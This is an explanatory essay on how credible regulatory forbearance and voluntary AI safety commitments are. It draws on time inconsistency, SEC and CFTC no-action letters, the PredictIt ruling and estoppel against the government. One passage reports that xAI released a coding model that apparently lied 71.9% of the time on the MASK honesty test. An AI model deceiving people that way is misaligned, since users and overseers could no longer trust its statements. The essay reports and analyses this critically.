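# How credible are regulatory forbearance and voluntary safety commitments in AI

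## What makes a promise binding

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's choice not to apply or enforce a rule against someone the rule covers. A voluntary safety commitment is a company's public promise to follow a practice that no law required at the time. Both are common in AI. Much of the law that applies to AI products is older than the products, so regulators sometimes choose not to enforce a rule. Where no law applies, AI companies have voluntarily offered precautions. Forbearance is also a kind of promise, and both kinds are hard to rely on because the promisor can usually change its mind, by which time the other side may have acted on the promise.

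### A regulator's promise and a company's promise

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave a small example of forbearance in January 2026. Some software takes a patient's data and gives the doctor a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA reads the statute to mean that such software can count as a medical device and carry the legal duties of one. But the agency announced that it "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other legal criteria, as quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The statute's requirements remain law, but the FDA does not intend to enforce them for these products, as Foley's *Digital Health Policy* explains.

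Enforcement discretion is the executive's power to decide which violations of law to pursue. Every agency needs some because none has the staff to pursue everything, and American courts seldom interfere. *Accountability for Nonenforcement* (2025) attributes this restraint to *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that shields even large shifts in enforcement from judicial review, unless an agency adopts a forward-looking programme of not enforcing the law against a whole category of people. The law professor Zachary Price said in an interview on Maine Public (2025) that officials can only choose which cases to pursue, and have no authority over whether a law has effect.

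A firm that benefits from forbearance is therefore still breaking the rule, or at least still subject to it. *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024), a guide for inventors from the National Institutes of Health, warns that the FDA keeps the right to enforce later if unexpected risks emerge. The guide's example is the laboratory-developed test, which a laboratory designs and runs in-house. The FDA left these tests alone for years, then announced in 2024 that it would phase out the leniency over four years. A federal court threw out the new rule in 2025, so the laboratories were protected by the court's decision rather than by any FDA promise. Agencies can offer forbearance through guidance of this sort or through no-action letters, in which staff say they will not recommend enforcement against conduct described to them.

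AI companies put many of their promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what it does if it finds them. These promises are usually conditional. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example that if a model could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction, its developer must have certain protections in place. The condition is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

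xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used a similar form in 2025 for honesty. It promised not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will state what it otherwise treats as false. One week later, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model for coding. Model Republic objects that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts on its own, as coding models do. Whichever reading is better, xAI had written the rule and xAI decided what it covered.

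### Why a sincere promise can fail

A promise made in good faith can still be broken, because the plan that is best today may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account of it.

The simplest example in Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" is a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can work out that once the houses stand, it will be sensible for the government to protect them. So they build, the government builds the dams, and society ends up worse off even though everyone acted sensibly.

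The mathematics isolates the step where the plan breaks down. Let there be two periods, with policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ and private decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$. The functions $X_1$ and $X_2$ describe how people's decisions respond to policy, and $S$ measures how well society does. People choose $x_1$ while looking ahead to $\pi_2$. The best overall plan sets the second policy so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0$$

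The terms before the bracketed part cover the second policy's effects in the second period. The bracketed part, with its multiplier, covers what people did earlier because they expected that policy. By the second period, people have already made those decisions, so a policymaker who then does what is best drops the bracketed part. That policymaker chooses a different policy unless expectations never influenced the earlier decisions, or the change in those decisions made no difference to society.

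Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises because nothing makes a later policymaker take into account the policy's effect on decisions people made earlier, not because policymakers are short-sighted. Their result holds even for a single government that never changes its goals and knows exactly what its actions will do. Elections add a simpler problem, since the next government may never have supported the promise.

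Forbearance fits this pattern closely. A regulator that wants firms to invest in a new product promises leniency, and once they have invested, it no longer needs the promise. A safety pledge fits too. The company benefits early, when legislators hold off and customers and recruits feel reassured. The burden comes later, when a model is finished but its safeguards are not, and keeping the pledge means delaying the release.

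In principle, a promise becomes credible when some mechanism would leave the promiser worse off for breaking it. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* makes this point about central banks. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already shown how a person might build such a mechanism. A buyer would pay $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that $16,000 is the limit. Saying so proves nothing, but if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000, the claim becomes true. The buyer gains credibility by giving up some freedom. Schelling notes, however, that the seller can undo this by buying the buyer's release from the third party.

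*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. They may be wrong, either by trusting a promise that the actor will drop as soon as it becomes inconvenient or by distrusting one that the actor would have made great sacrifices to keep.

### Two small calculations

Suppose a firm can sell a product only if a regulator leaves a certain rule unenforced. The firm gains $5 million if the forbearance holds and loses $40 million in penalties and scrapped investment if it does not. If $p$ is the chance of reversal, the expected gain in millions of dollars is $5(1-p)-40p = 5-45p$, which is positive only when $p$ is below 1 in 9, or about 11%. Relying on a promise that is 85% likely to hold would still lose the firm $1.75 million on average.

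The chance of reversal also builds up over the limitation period, the time after a violation within which the government can still bring a case. Suppose that period is five years and the chance of reversal is 3% in each. The forbearance then survives all five years with probability $0.97^5$, about 86%, so the total chance of reversal is 14% and the firm should stay out. At 2% a year, the total is just under 10% and the firm should go ahead. Very few outsiders could tell a 2% annual risk from a 3% one. This also hurts the regulator, because even one that fully intends to keep its word gets no new product if firms cannot recognize that intention.

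Suppose an AI lab has made a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. Pausing would cost the lab $200 million. If it breaks the pledge, outsiders notice half the time, and the lost trust then costs it $300 million. The expected cost of breaking the pledge is therefore $150 million, which is less than the cost of pausing, so the lab breaks it.

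That same lab may have been sincere when it made the pledge. Suppose it had no close competitor at the time and expected a pause to cost only 100. Keeping the promise would then have cost less than breaking it, and only the competition has changed since. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave roughly this reason when the company dropped its own promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

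*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes from such pressures that even a company that wants to be safe cannot credibly promise to stay safe without outside enforcement. The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. With a pause costing 200, the pledge holds if outsiders notice breaches more than two thirds of the time, or if a noticed breach costs more than 400. Neither requires a court, although a court would help with both. A rule that made competitors pause too could also make the pledge hold, by bringing the cost of a pause below 150.

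Both calculations leave things out. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $40 million should want better odds than 1 in 9. The lab's leaders may also think that releasing the model could cause a disaster, and if so, they should count that risk among the losses from breaking the pledge. People who make safety pledges often think this, which is one reason not to treat the numbers as a prediction.

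### Five questions to ask of any promise

Scholars of international law have long studied promises that no sovereign enforces. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades international agreements by obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision (how clearly the rules define the conduct) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules). Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and precise but gives outside bodies almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise and expressly not binding.

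That scheme deliberately leaves out whether anyone complies. To judge whether a promise will hold, one needs to add the promisor's ways out and its incentives, which gives five questions:

1. Did the promisor have the power to bind itself and its successors?
2. How specific is the promise?
3. What exits does it contain?
4. Who can enforce it?
5. What does breaking it cost?

The power to bind comes first because the other conditions may not matter without it. Agency staff may be unable to bind the agency's leaders, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. A company has wide power to bind itself by contract but seldom uses it for safety. Instead, it publishes a policy that the same management can rewrite. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts this unilateral revision among the main weaknesses of AI companies' commitments.

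Specificity matters because nobody can detect a breach of a vague promise. In Schelling's example, a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible," but no one can tell whether it kept its word because exports may rise or fall for many reasons. The parties may have to settle for a measurable stand-in, such as a fixed increase in exports. xAI's 50% line was such a stand-in. The number was precise, but the dispute was about which models it covered, which had not been precisely defined. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) also calls for clear definitions, along with public verification.

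A promise can contain exits, such as conditions, exceptions and escape clauses. An escape clause lets the promisor lower its own requirements, for example if a competitor does not match them. Schelling observed that a threat is weaker if the other side can see a loophole in it, and the same is true of promises. Still, some exits are reasonable. The FDA would be reckless to promise never to act against a product that turned out to hurt people, and an AI company may learn that its tests measure the wrong thing. An exit that the promisor can use only after an outside event that others can check weakens a promise much less than one it can use whenever it likes.

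The largest loophole in a voluntary commitment is usually the company's power to edit it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions omitted 64% of the changes that mattered if a vague mention counts as an omission, and 30% on a more lenient standard. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Quiet editing makes outsiders less likely to notice that a company has dropped a commitment. It also reduces the penalty if they do notice, because a company that changed its policy first has not, strictly speaking, broken it.

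Schelling remarked that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise." A company benefits from being open to lawsuits because nobody would lend it money otherwise. A pledge to the public at large usually gives no particular person the right to sue to enforce it.

### Legal force and practical force

A promise has legal force if a court or another official body can compel the promisor to keep it or pay for breaking it. It has practical force if breaking it would hurt the promisor in other ways, such as by damaging its reputation, driving away staff or customers, or making the other side refuse to deal with it again. North, in *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, reports a related distinction from the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle. A commitment can be credible because the promisor will still want to honour it when the time comes, or because the promisor will have no alternative.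 Practical force always works by making the promisor want to keep the promise. Legal force often does too, since a company can choose to break its promise and pay damages.

Promises of forbearance tend to be weak in law. The legal question is whether courts will protect reliance, which means acting on a promise in a way that leaves one worse off if the promisor breaks it. Price, in *Reliance on Nonenforcement*, finds that American courts sometimes protect people whom officials wrongly told that their conduct was lawful. Courts generally refuse to protect people who were told only that they would not be prosecuted, even when the result is harsh. They refuse because of the separation of powers. If reliance on such a promise were a defence, the executive could cancel any statute by inviting people to break it.

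Firms still rely on these assurances, mostly without harm. Price, writing just after the 2016 election, noted that the government had normally kept its promises of non-enforcement, but worried that the informal norms behind this record might not last. An agency needs the cooperation of the same industry year after year, so a reputation for breaking its word would hurt it even though no judge would intervene.

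AI companies' pledges depend even more heavily on practical force, which works only under certain conditions. Schelling points out that pledging one's reputation requires that others can see both the promise and whether it was kept. A safety test that a company runs in private, on a model that outsiders have never used, does not meet that condition unless someone independent can inspect it. The promisor must also expect future dealings worth more than the gain from cheating now. North makes the same point about kings, who had reason to respect their subjects' property while they expected a long reign, but found confiscation attractive when a war emptied the treasury. A government in its last year of office has a similarly short horizon, and so does an AI company that expects the next few months to decide whether it leads the market or drops out of it.

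## SEC no-action letters and the withdrawal of PredictIt's letter

For decades, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, have written no-action letters. These letters have almost no legal force, but lawyers have let clients spend money relying on them. What protects those clients is mostly the staff's reputation. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, write similar letters. In 2022 they withdrew one from PredictIt, a market where people bet on politics, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether an agency can withdraw such a promise without giving a reason.

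### From request to letter

In 2008 the TCW Group, an investment firm, wanted its subsidiaries to send prospective clients material about how some of their past investments had performed. An adviser can easily mislead people by showing only the winners, and the SEC had a rule about such advertising. TCW proposed to list at least five of the holdings that had helped performance most and an equal number of those that had hurt it most, and asked SEC staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement if it did so. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Oversight of and Compliance With Conditions and Representations Related to Exemptive Orders* (2011) gives this example and describes the procedure.

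A firm's request for a no-action letter must describe the planned activity, analyse the facts, discuss the laws that might apply and set out any precautions the firm will take. A staff member, usually a lawyer, reviews it. If staff agree, they reply that on those facts they would not recommend enforcement action to the commissioners who head the agency. They then publish the request and the reply. A firm can ask staff to delay publication, and if they intend to refuse the delay, the firm has 30 days to withdraw its request for a letter. If it withdraws, under the regulation as FindLaw prints it, staff send no reply and do not make the request public.

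A no-action letter's assurance covers only the facts in the request. This mattered a great deal in the late 1960s, when most requests came from people who wanted to sell unregistered shares. The legality of a sale depended on whether they had bought the shares to resell them. According to Lockhart's *SEC No-Action Letters*, staff would normally refuse someone who wanted to sell after only six months, because such a short wait suggested that they had always planned to resell. Staff might accept the same sale from someone whose finances had unexpectedly collapsed since buying. Even after a letter was granted, the SEC's enforcement staff felt free to investigate until they had established that the sale matched the facts in the request.

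According to the SEC, firms other than the recipient can sometimes rely on a no-action letter if their facts are substantially similar. But the SEC Office of Inspector General found that the divisions that issue the letters had no coordinated way of monitoring whether firms kept to their conditions, and a sample of examination reports showed numerous failures to comply. A firm can therefore stop meeting the terms of its letter and lose the protection long before anyone at the SEC notices.

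However careful the firm is, the commissioners can still sue it, because only staff signed the letter. Staff can also change their minds, and an investor who thinks the conduct is illegal can still sue the firm.

The SEC can also issue an exemptive order, which is stronger than a no-action letter because it frees a firm from a rule, usually on conditions. According to a 1977 internal SEC memo quoted by the SEC Office of Inspector General, an exemption stops the Commission from suing under the rule, and in practice stops private parties too, provided that the facts the firm gave were accurate and complete. To grant one under the main securities statutes, however, the SEC generally has to conclude that it serves the public interest and is consistent with protecting investors. So when the SEC issues only a no-action letter, it often had the power to bind itself.

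### Why lawyers rely on letters that bind nobody

Edward Gadsby, then the SEC's chairman, said in 1960 that no-action letters were not binding but that lawyers found them important and useful. By 1968 one SEC division was producing about 5,000 letters a year. Lockhart, who studied the process soon afterwards, found that the Commission itself treated the assurance as binding, although no court had settled whether it had to. The 1977 memo similarly called it "very unlikely" that the Commission would sue where staff had promised no action. Honouring the letters also kept requests coming, and the SEC learned from each request what a firm was planning.

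At first the SEC kept its no-action letters private. Law firms collected any copies they heard about, and knowing what staff had told others gave them a professional advantage. In *SECret Garden*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2019) recalls an argument in the late 1960s between Kenneth Davis, a law professor, and Manuel Cohen, then SEC chairman. Davis called the letters secret law and "an abomination". Cohen replied that they might be lore, but they were not law.

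In 1970 the SEC decided to publish the no-action letters, but warned that staff could reconsider them and that nobody should treat them as precedents binding on the Commission. Publication undermined this warning, because lawyers could now look up what staff had accepted before and had reason to advise clients on that basis. Publication also made a broken promise easier to see, which is one of the conditions Schelling set for a pledge of reputation to work.

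The leading judgment on the legal status of no-action letters arose from a dispute with Cracker Barrel, a restaurant chain. In 1991 the company announced that it would no longer employ gay people, and it fired several. After protests it rescinded the policy but did not rehire them. New York City's pension fund for public employees, NYCERS, owned shares in the company and proposed a shareholder vote on banning such discrimination. SEC Rule 14a-8 generally requires a company to include shareholders' proposals in the papers it sends out before its annual meeting, with an exception for proposals about "ordinary business operations". Since 1976 the SEC had read the exception narrowly, so that companies could not use it to exclude proposals on matters with significant policy implications.

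In October 1992, SEC staff granted Cracker Barrel's request for a no-action letter and announced that they would from then on treat employment policies as ordinary business, even when a social issue was involved. The Commission reviewed the letter and upheld it. NYCERS and two other investors sued, arguing that the SEC could not reverse its policy without first asking for public comment. The investors won in district court but lost on appeal in 1995.

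According to Syfert's *New York City Employees' Ret. Sys. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n*, the appeals court reasoned that the letter changed nobody's legal rights. The SEC could still sue Cracker Barrel, the company could still include the proposal, and a court hearing a private suit could still find that leaving it out broke the rule. In 1986 a court had found such a violation and granted an injunction, even though the company in that case had a letter in its favour. Because a letter has little legal force, the SEC did not have to follow the procedure for making binding rules. The investors' proper course was to sue Cracker Barrel.

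The opinion adds that even judges who agreed with a no-action letter had almost always worked through the question for themselves. *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (Nagy, 1998) found instead that many courts treated staff letters as if the full Commission had issued them, and accepted their reading of the law without analysing it. Both accounts may be right, since the opinion's examples come from shareholder-proposal cases and Nagy looked at securities law more broadly. If Nagy is right, a letter can be valuable in a private suit even though it does not bind the court.

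SEC leaders have repeatedly said that staff views are not binding. Jay Clayton, then chairman, said so in September 2018, adding that they create no enforceable rights or obligations. Under the SEC's own rules, however, the public can rely on a senior official's statement as the view of that official's division. This gives the public some assurance, though much less than a commitment from the Commission would.

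Peirce accepts Clayton's point about the law but doubts that it describes how the industry works in practice. She mainly objects to unpublished staff guidance. She had heard of examiners who judged firms against draft no-action letters and notes of telephone calls, and of staff who refused whole categories of applications for reasons not found in any rule. In later remarks on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Peirce added that nobody can challenge such guidance in court because it is not a final agency decision, "so everybody silently complies". Informality thus lets the SEC withdraw its leniency freely and also protects its demands from challenge in court.

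### How often the SEC has gone back on a letter

Nobody seems to have published the rate at which SEC no-action letters are withdrawn. JD Supra's *Use of Non-Binding SEC Staff Guidance Called Into Question* reports that only a very small proportion of the letters issued had been withdrawn before 2018. Nagy found that the Commission seldom disagreed with its staff, and that when it did, it generally announced that the public could no longer rely on the staff's earlier view. This is much milder than suing a firm for what it did while the letter was in effect.

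The best available data come from a list of withdrawn and modified staff statements kept by the SEC's *Division of Investment Management* (2025). The list is not exhaustive, but its entries, of which there are at least about 200, suggest that letters usually end for routine reasons. More than 130 entries carry the same date, 4 November 2022, and refer to the same new regulation on advertising and on paying people to find clients. One of these was TCW's letter, which had lasted 14 years. Others dated from the early 1970s and had lasted about half a century. The list does not show how many letters the division wrote in all, so a firm cannot use it to calculate the odds that a letter will be withdrawn or modified.

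A firm can accept a higher chance of reversal if a withdrawal applies only to future conduct. In the earlier example, a firm stood to gain $5 million if forbearance held and lose $40 million if it did not, so it needed the chance of reversal to be below 1 in 9. Suppose $30 million of that loss was penalties for past conduct. If the agency withdraws the letter for the future only, the firm loses only the other $10 million. Its expected gain is then $5(1-p)-10p = 5-15p$, and it can go ahead with any chance of reversal below 1 in 3. This may explain much of the lawyers' confidence, since they can rely on a letter that might not last as long as they believe the SEC will not punish people for having trusted it.

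Still, a withdrawal can upset an industry. In 2004 staff wrote letters to Egan-Jones and Institutional Shareholder Services, two proxy advisers, which are firms that recommend how to vote on company matters. Investment managers vote on behalf of their clients and sometimes have a conflict of interest, which they can avoid by following independent advice. The letters dealt with when a proxy adviser was independent enough. Staff withdrew both on 13 September 2018, the day of Clayton's statement, and both were still on the SEC's list of withdrawn letters in May 2025. Peirce welcomed the decision, saying that staff should never have issued the letters and that the industry that had grown up around them needed a fresh look. The managers' underlying duties did not change, because they came from a rule the Commission had adopted in 2003, but managers lost an assurance they had held for 14 years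 about one way of meeting those duties.

SEC staff have also cut back on answering requests about shareholder proposals, the kind of request behind the Cracker Barrel case. *Proxy Season Highlights* (Goldberg, Sasfai and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff granted nearly 70% of companies' requests in the 2025 season, under new guidance that reversed about four years of earlier positions. On 17 November 2025, the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance announced that it would stop answering most requests until the end of September 2026. Its stated reasons included the pressure on staff after a long government shutdown (*Shareholder Proposals*, 2025). A company could still obtain a letter by declaring, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. But staff would rely on that declaration alone and would not assess whether the company was right (Cleary Gottlieb,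 2026).

On 14 August 2026 the division stopped answering requests about shareholder proposals altogether until further notice, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). Companies must still notify the SEC when they intend to leave a proposal out.

The SEC broke no promise, because it had said since 1976 that it was not obliged to reply. But companies now have to decide for themselves whether they can exclude a shareholder proposal, and a shareholder who disagrees has no one to settle the dispute informally and may have to sue. In 2025, for example, the chip maker Skyworks Solutions let shareholders vote on a proposal to remove supermajority requirements, and 98.8% supported it. In 2026 it excluded a proposal based on the same template. *The Impact of SEC Punting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports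 the case but warns that isolated examples can support almost any view of the new policy.

Crypto firms have had particular reason to want no-action letters, because it is often unclear whether a digital token counts as a security. In 2019 staff gave one to TurnKey Jet, whose token worked like a prepaid gift certificate. Buyers had no reason to expect a profit, since TurnKey planned to restrict the token's price and transfer. As Perkins Coie's *SEC's FinHub Publishes Framework* observed, most digital assets are nothing like TurnKey's token, so few other firms could use the letter. Staff statements on crypto have also been short-lived. In May 2025 the SEC withdrew one from 2020 on the custody of digital assets and another from 2021 on funds that invest in bitcoin futures.

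### PredictIt and its letter

PredictIt opened in 2014 as a research project of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand. Its traders buy shares in political outcomes, such as a candidate winning a nomination. A share pays $1 if the outcome happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 56 cents suggests that traders see roughly a 56% chance. Anyone who offers such contracts in the United States normally has to register with the CFTC, but the university asked for a no-action letter instead. It promised a small, non-profit market in which no one could invest more than $850 and no contract could have more than 5,000 traders, and it agreed to let researchers use the data.

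The CFTC's Division of Market Oversight issued PredictIt's no-action letter in October 2014. The division wrote that the letter gave only the division's views, not necessarily the Commission's, and that it could change or end the relief at its discretion.

According to Judge Duncan (2023) in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, the division withdrew the letter in August 2022, stating that the university had not complied with its terms. It did not identify which terms, and it directed that all remaining contracts close by 15 February 2023. The university did not sue, but traders, academics and companies that helped run the market did. Less than three weeks before the deadline, a district court in Texas had still not ruled on their request for an injunction, and the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit intervened to keep the market open.

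In March 2023 the division replaced its notice with one that gave reasons. Among other things, it accused the university of letting a for-profit company, Aristotle, operate the market. The division described the withdrawal as preliminary and invited the university to object, but it also declared the no-action letter void.

The Fifth Circuit decided the appeal in July 2023, by two votes to one. Federal courts can normally review only an agency's final actions, and judges elsewhere had held that no-action letters did not qualify. Judge Duncan reached the opposite conclusion. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, counts granting a licence as agency action and defines a licence to include any "form of permission". Duncan reasoned that the letter was a licence because the university had sought permission to run its market before investing heavily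 in it, and that withdrawing the letter was therefore agency action too.

Duncan reasoned that the withdrawal was also final, because nobody could appeal it within the CFTC and it had legal consequences. Under the CFTC's regulation, the recipient of a letter "may rely" on it. Duncan took those words to mean that the agency had given up some of its freedom to enforce, which it regained by withdrawing the letter.

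The last issue was whether the court could review the withdrawal at all, since *Heckler v. Chaney* keeps courts from second-guessing an agency's choice not to enforce. The CFTC argued that withdrawing a letter was the same kind of choice. Duncan distinguished the cases supporting that argument because they involved outsiders trying to make an agency act against someone who held a letter. PredictIt's supporters objected to how the CFTC had cancelled a letter that its own regulation had told people they could rely on. They were not asking the court to order or forbid a prosecution.

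Judge Graves, who dissented, was unconvinced. Under the same regulation, a letter binds only the division that issued it, not the Commission, and Graves thought it a stretch to call a promise not to recommend prosecution a formal consent. Judge Ho, who voted with Duncan, acknowledged that no other appeals court had treated a no-action letter or its withdrawal as final agency action and that some had held the opposite. He concurred because he thought the question was close enough to justify protecting the market until a trial.

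The dissent's view of the letter's legal effect fits the text better. "May rely" can sensibly mean that the recipient may count on the division's recommendation, without implying that the whole CFTC has given anything up. Duncan's stronger argument is the practical one that the division had told PredictIt to shut down, which is hard to regard as informal advice.

Once the majority had decided that it could review the withdrawal, it found the remaining questions easy. An agency has to explain its decisions, and in August 2022 the division did not explain the withdrawal or why it could not let existing contracts run to their natural end. The judges refused to accept the reasons in the division's March notice, because the notice violated their order keeping the market open. They also found those reasons weak. For instance, the division claimed that monitoring PredictIt would cost too much but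 did not say how much. It also had not offered the university a chance to correct the alleged violations, which the statute generally requires before an agency revokes a licence.

The majority concluded that the withdrawal was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the statute's term for a decision without adequate reasons. It told the district court to issue a preliminary injunction, so PredictIt could stay open while the lawsuit continued. An earlier order barred the CFTC from closing the market until 60 days after a final judgment.

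### A right to reasons

The ruling entitles people who rely on a letter to a reasoned decision if the agency withdraws it. The agency must identify what went wrong, take account of what people have invested and consider less drastic alternatives. If the letter counts as a licence, the agency must usually also give the holder a chance to correct the problem. These requirements delay withdrawal and make it harder for an agency to drop a promise merely because it has become inconvenient.

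A no-action letter does not give anyone a permanent right to leniency. The majority did not hold that the CFTC had to let PredictIt operate, and it left intact the passage reserving the division's power to end the relief. Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* suggests that a new, properly reasoned decision by the full Commission would presumably survive the objections that defeated the staff's second notice. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a law review article that uses PredictIt as its example, likewise describes a no-action letter as falling short of a promise not to enforce in future. A firm that wins in court also does not recover its losses, because the federal government is generally immune from damages claims, so an injunction that arrives after the business has closed may be worth very little.

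It is also doubtful how far the ruling protects holders of SEC letters. The SEC's rule provides only that the public can rely on a senior official's statement as representing a division's views, which is weaker than the CFTC's wording. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit itself, in an unpublished opinion that Syfert lists, described SEC letters as nonbinding statements of intent not to prosecute.

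The CFTC had warned the court that if people could sue over informal letters, agencies would write fewer of them, and the public would lose more than it gained. Duncan took the point seriously but answered that giving adequate reasons is part of what makes an agency's decisions legitimate. Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law for *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions* (2023) mostly expected delay. They thought staff would add internal reviews and write longer explanations, and might hesitate to grant relief to a whole market at once. By then two manufacturers' associations had already sued the SEC over three letters that postponed enforcement of a disclosure rule for bonds, arguing that the letters were the first sign that the rule covered bonds. That suit illustrates the CFTC's worry better than PredictIt's does, because it challenged letters that granted leniency.

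The objection has some force. Other agencies write no-action letters too, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gave one to the online lender Upstart, and a letter that takes a year to get doesn't help a small firm much. But there is little evidence that review has this effect. The SEC's retreat from shareholder proposals is not a clear example, because the SEC attributed it to its workload and the guidance already available and did not mention lawsuits.

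An agency that fears it won't be able to withdraw a letter can also give it an end date. SEC staff did this in October 2017 for firms facing a conflict between American law and new European rules on paying for investment research. They issued another letter in 2019, and both expired in July 2023. A firm with such a letter knows from the start how long it has to recover its investment, and the agency can let the letter expire without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

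## Relying on wrong official advice in OPM v. Richmond

The PredictIt ruling lets people demand reasons when an agency withdraws a promise, but it offers little to someone who has already acted on official advice that turns out to be wrong. Between private parties, the usual remedy is estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on a statement after someone else has reasonably relied on it to their detriment. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, tried to use estoppel to recover $3,993 from the federal government. He lost in the Supreme Court in 1990, in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*.

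### The welder and the outdated form

Poor eyesight forced Richmond out of his job at a Navy public works centre in San Diego in 1981. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal pensions, approved a disability annuity for him. He could take other work, but if he earned at least 80% of the current pay for his old job, he would legally count as recovered and lose the annuity. Originally this applied only if he earned that much in two consecutive years, but in 1982 Congress changed the test to a single year.

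Richmond drove a school bus part-time and earned an average of $12,494 a year from 1982 to 1985, which was under the limit. When he had the chance to work overtime in 1986, he first asked a Navy employee relations specialist how much he could earn. The specialist explained the old two-year rule and gave him an OPM form stating the same rule, which had been correct when OPM wrote the form in 1981. Richmond took the overtime and earned $19,936. He asked again in January 1987 and got the same wrong answer. OPM then stopped his annuity for six months, so he lost the $3,993, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's account.

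An administrative board rejected his claim because the Navy had misled him, not OPM. Richmond appealed without a lawyer, and two of three judges on the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with him. The Federal Circuit's *Charles Richmond v. Office of Personnel Management* (1988) lists the elements of ordinary estoppel:

1. The party making the statement knew the facts.
2. It intended the other side to act on the statement, or gave the other side good reason to think so.
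3. The other side did not know the true facts.
4. The other side relied on the statement and suffered for it.

The two judges found that all four requirements for estoppel were met. They also found "affirmative misconduct", which courts also require when the government is the party to be estopped. They thought it reckless to give a man who had asked for current information a summary of a law that Congress had changed about four years earlier. The government argued that everyone is presumed to know the law. The judges answered that this presumption was fair to government contractors, who often have lawyers, but not to a former welder who drove a bus.

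### Why estoppel rarely works against the government

The Supreme Court had been strict about claims based on wrong official advice long before *Richmond*. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers applied to a government-owned insurer to cover 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local agents that they were sowing 400 of those acres on land already used for winter wheat. The agents assured them that the whole crop qualified, and the insurer accepted the application. After a drought destroyed most of the crop, the insurer refused to pay. Less than two months before the farmers applied, it had published a regulation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that excluded reseeded land.

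The Court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but it ruled against the farmers by five votes to four. It held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority, and that a regulation in the Federal Register binds people who have never read it. Justice Jackson observed in dissent that a farmer who read the whole Register would never have time to plant anything. The majority had repeated an old saying that people must "turn square corners" when they deal with the government, and Jackson saw no reason why this should be "a one-way street".

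The claimant in *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984) had a weaker case. It was a non-profit home-care provider that received federal job-training grants covering some of its staff's pay. It asked whether it could also charge those salaries to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Travelers, the private company that handled its Medicare payments, told it several times that it could, but never in writing. The advice was wrong, and Travelers later demanded $71,480 back on the government's behalf. The provider had already spent the money on a large expansion.

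All nine justices agreed that the provider could not satisfy even the ordinary test for estoppel. It had lost only money that it should never have received. It also knew that Travelers was a go-between with no power to decide policy. The Court added that oral advice was a poor basis for reliance, because putting advice in writing makes an official think harder about it and allows others to check it.

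Richmond did better on both points. He had the advice in writing, on an OPM form. Whether he was worse off depends on the comparison. He earned about $7,400 more in 1986 than in an average earlier year, well above the $3,993 he lost. But with the right advice, he could have stopped working overtime just below the limit and kept his annuity. The Federal Circuit noted that he had gone only slightly over the limit, so the wrong advice probably cost him most of that $3,993.

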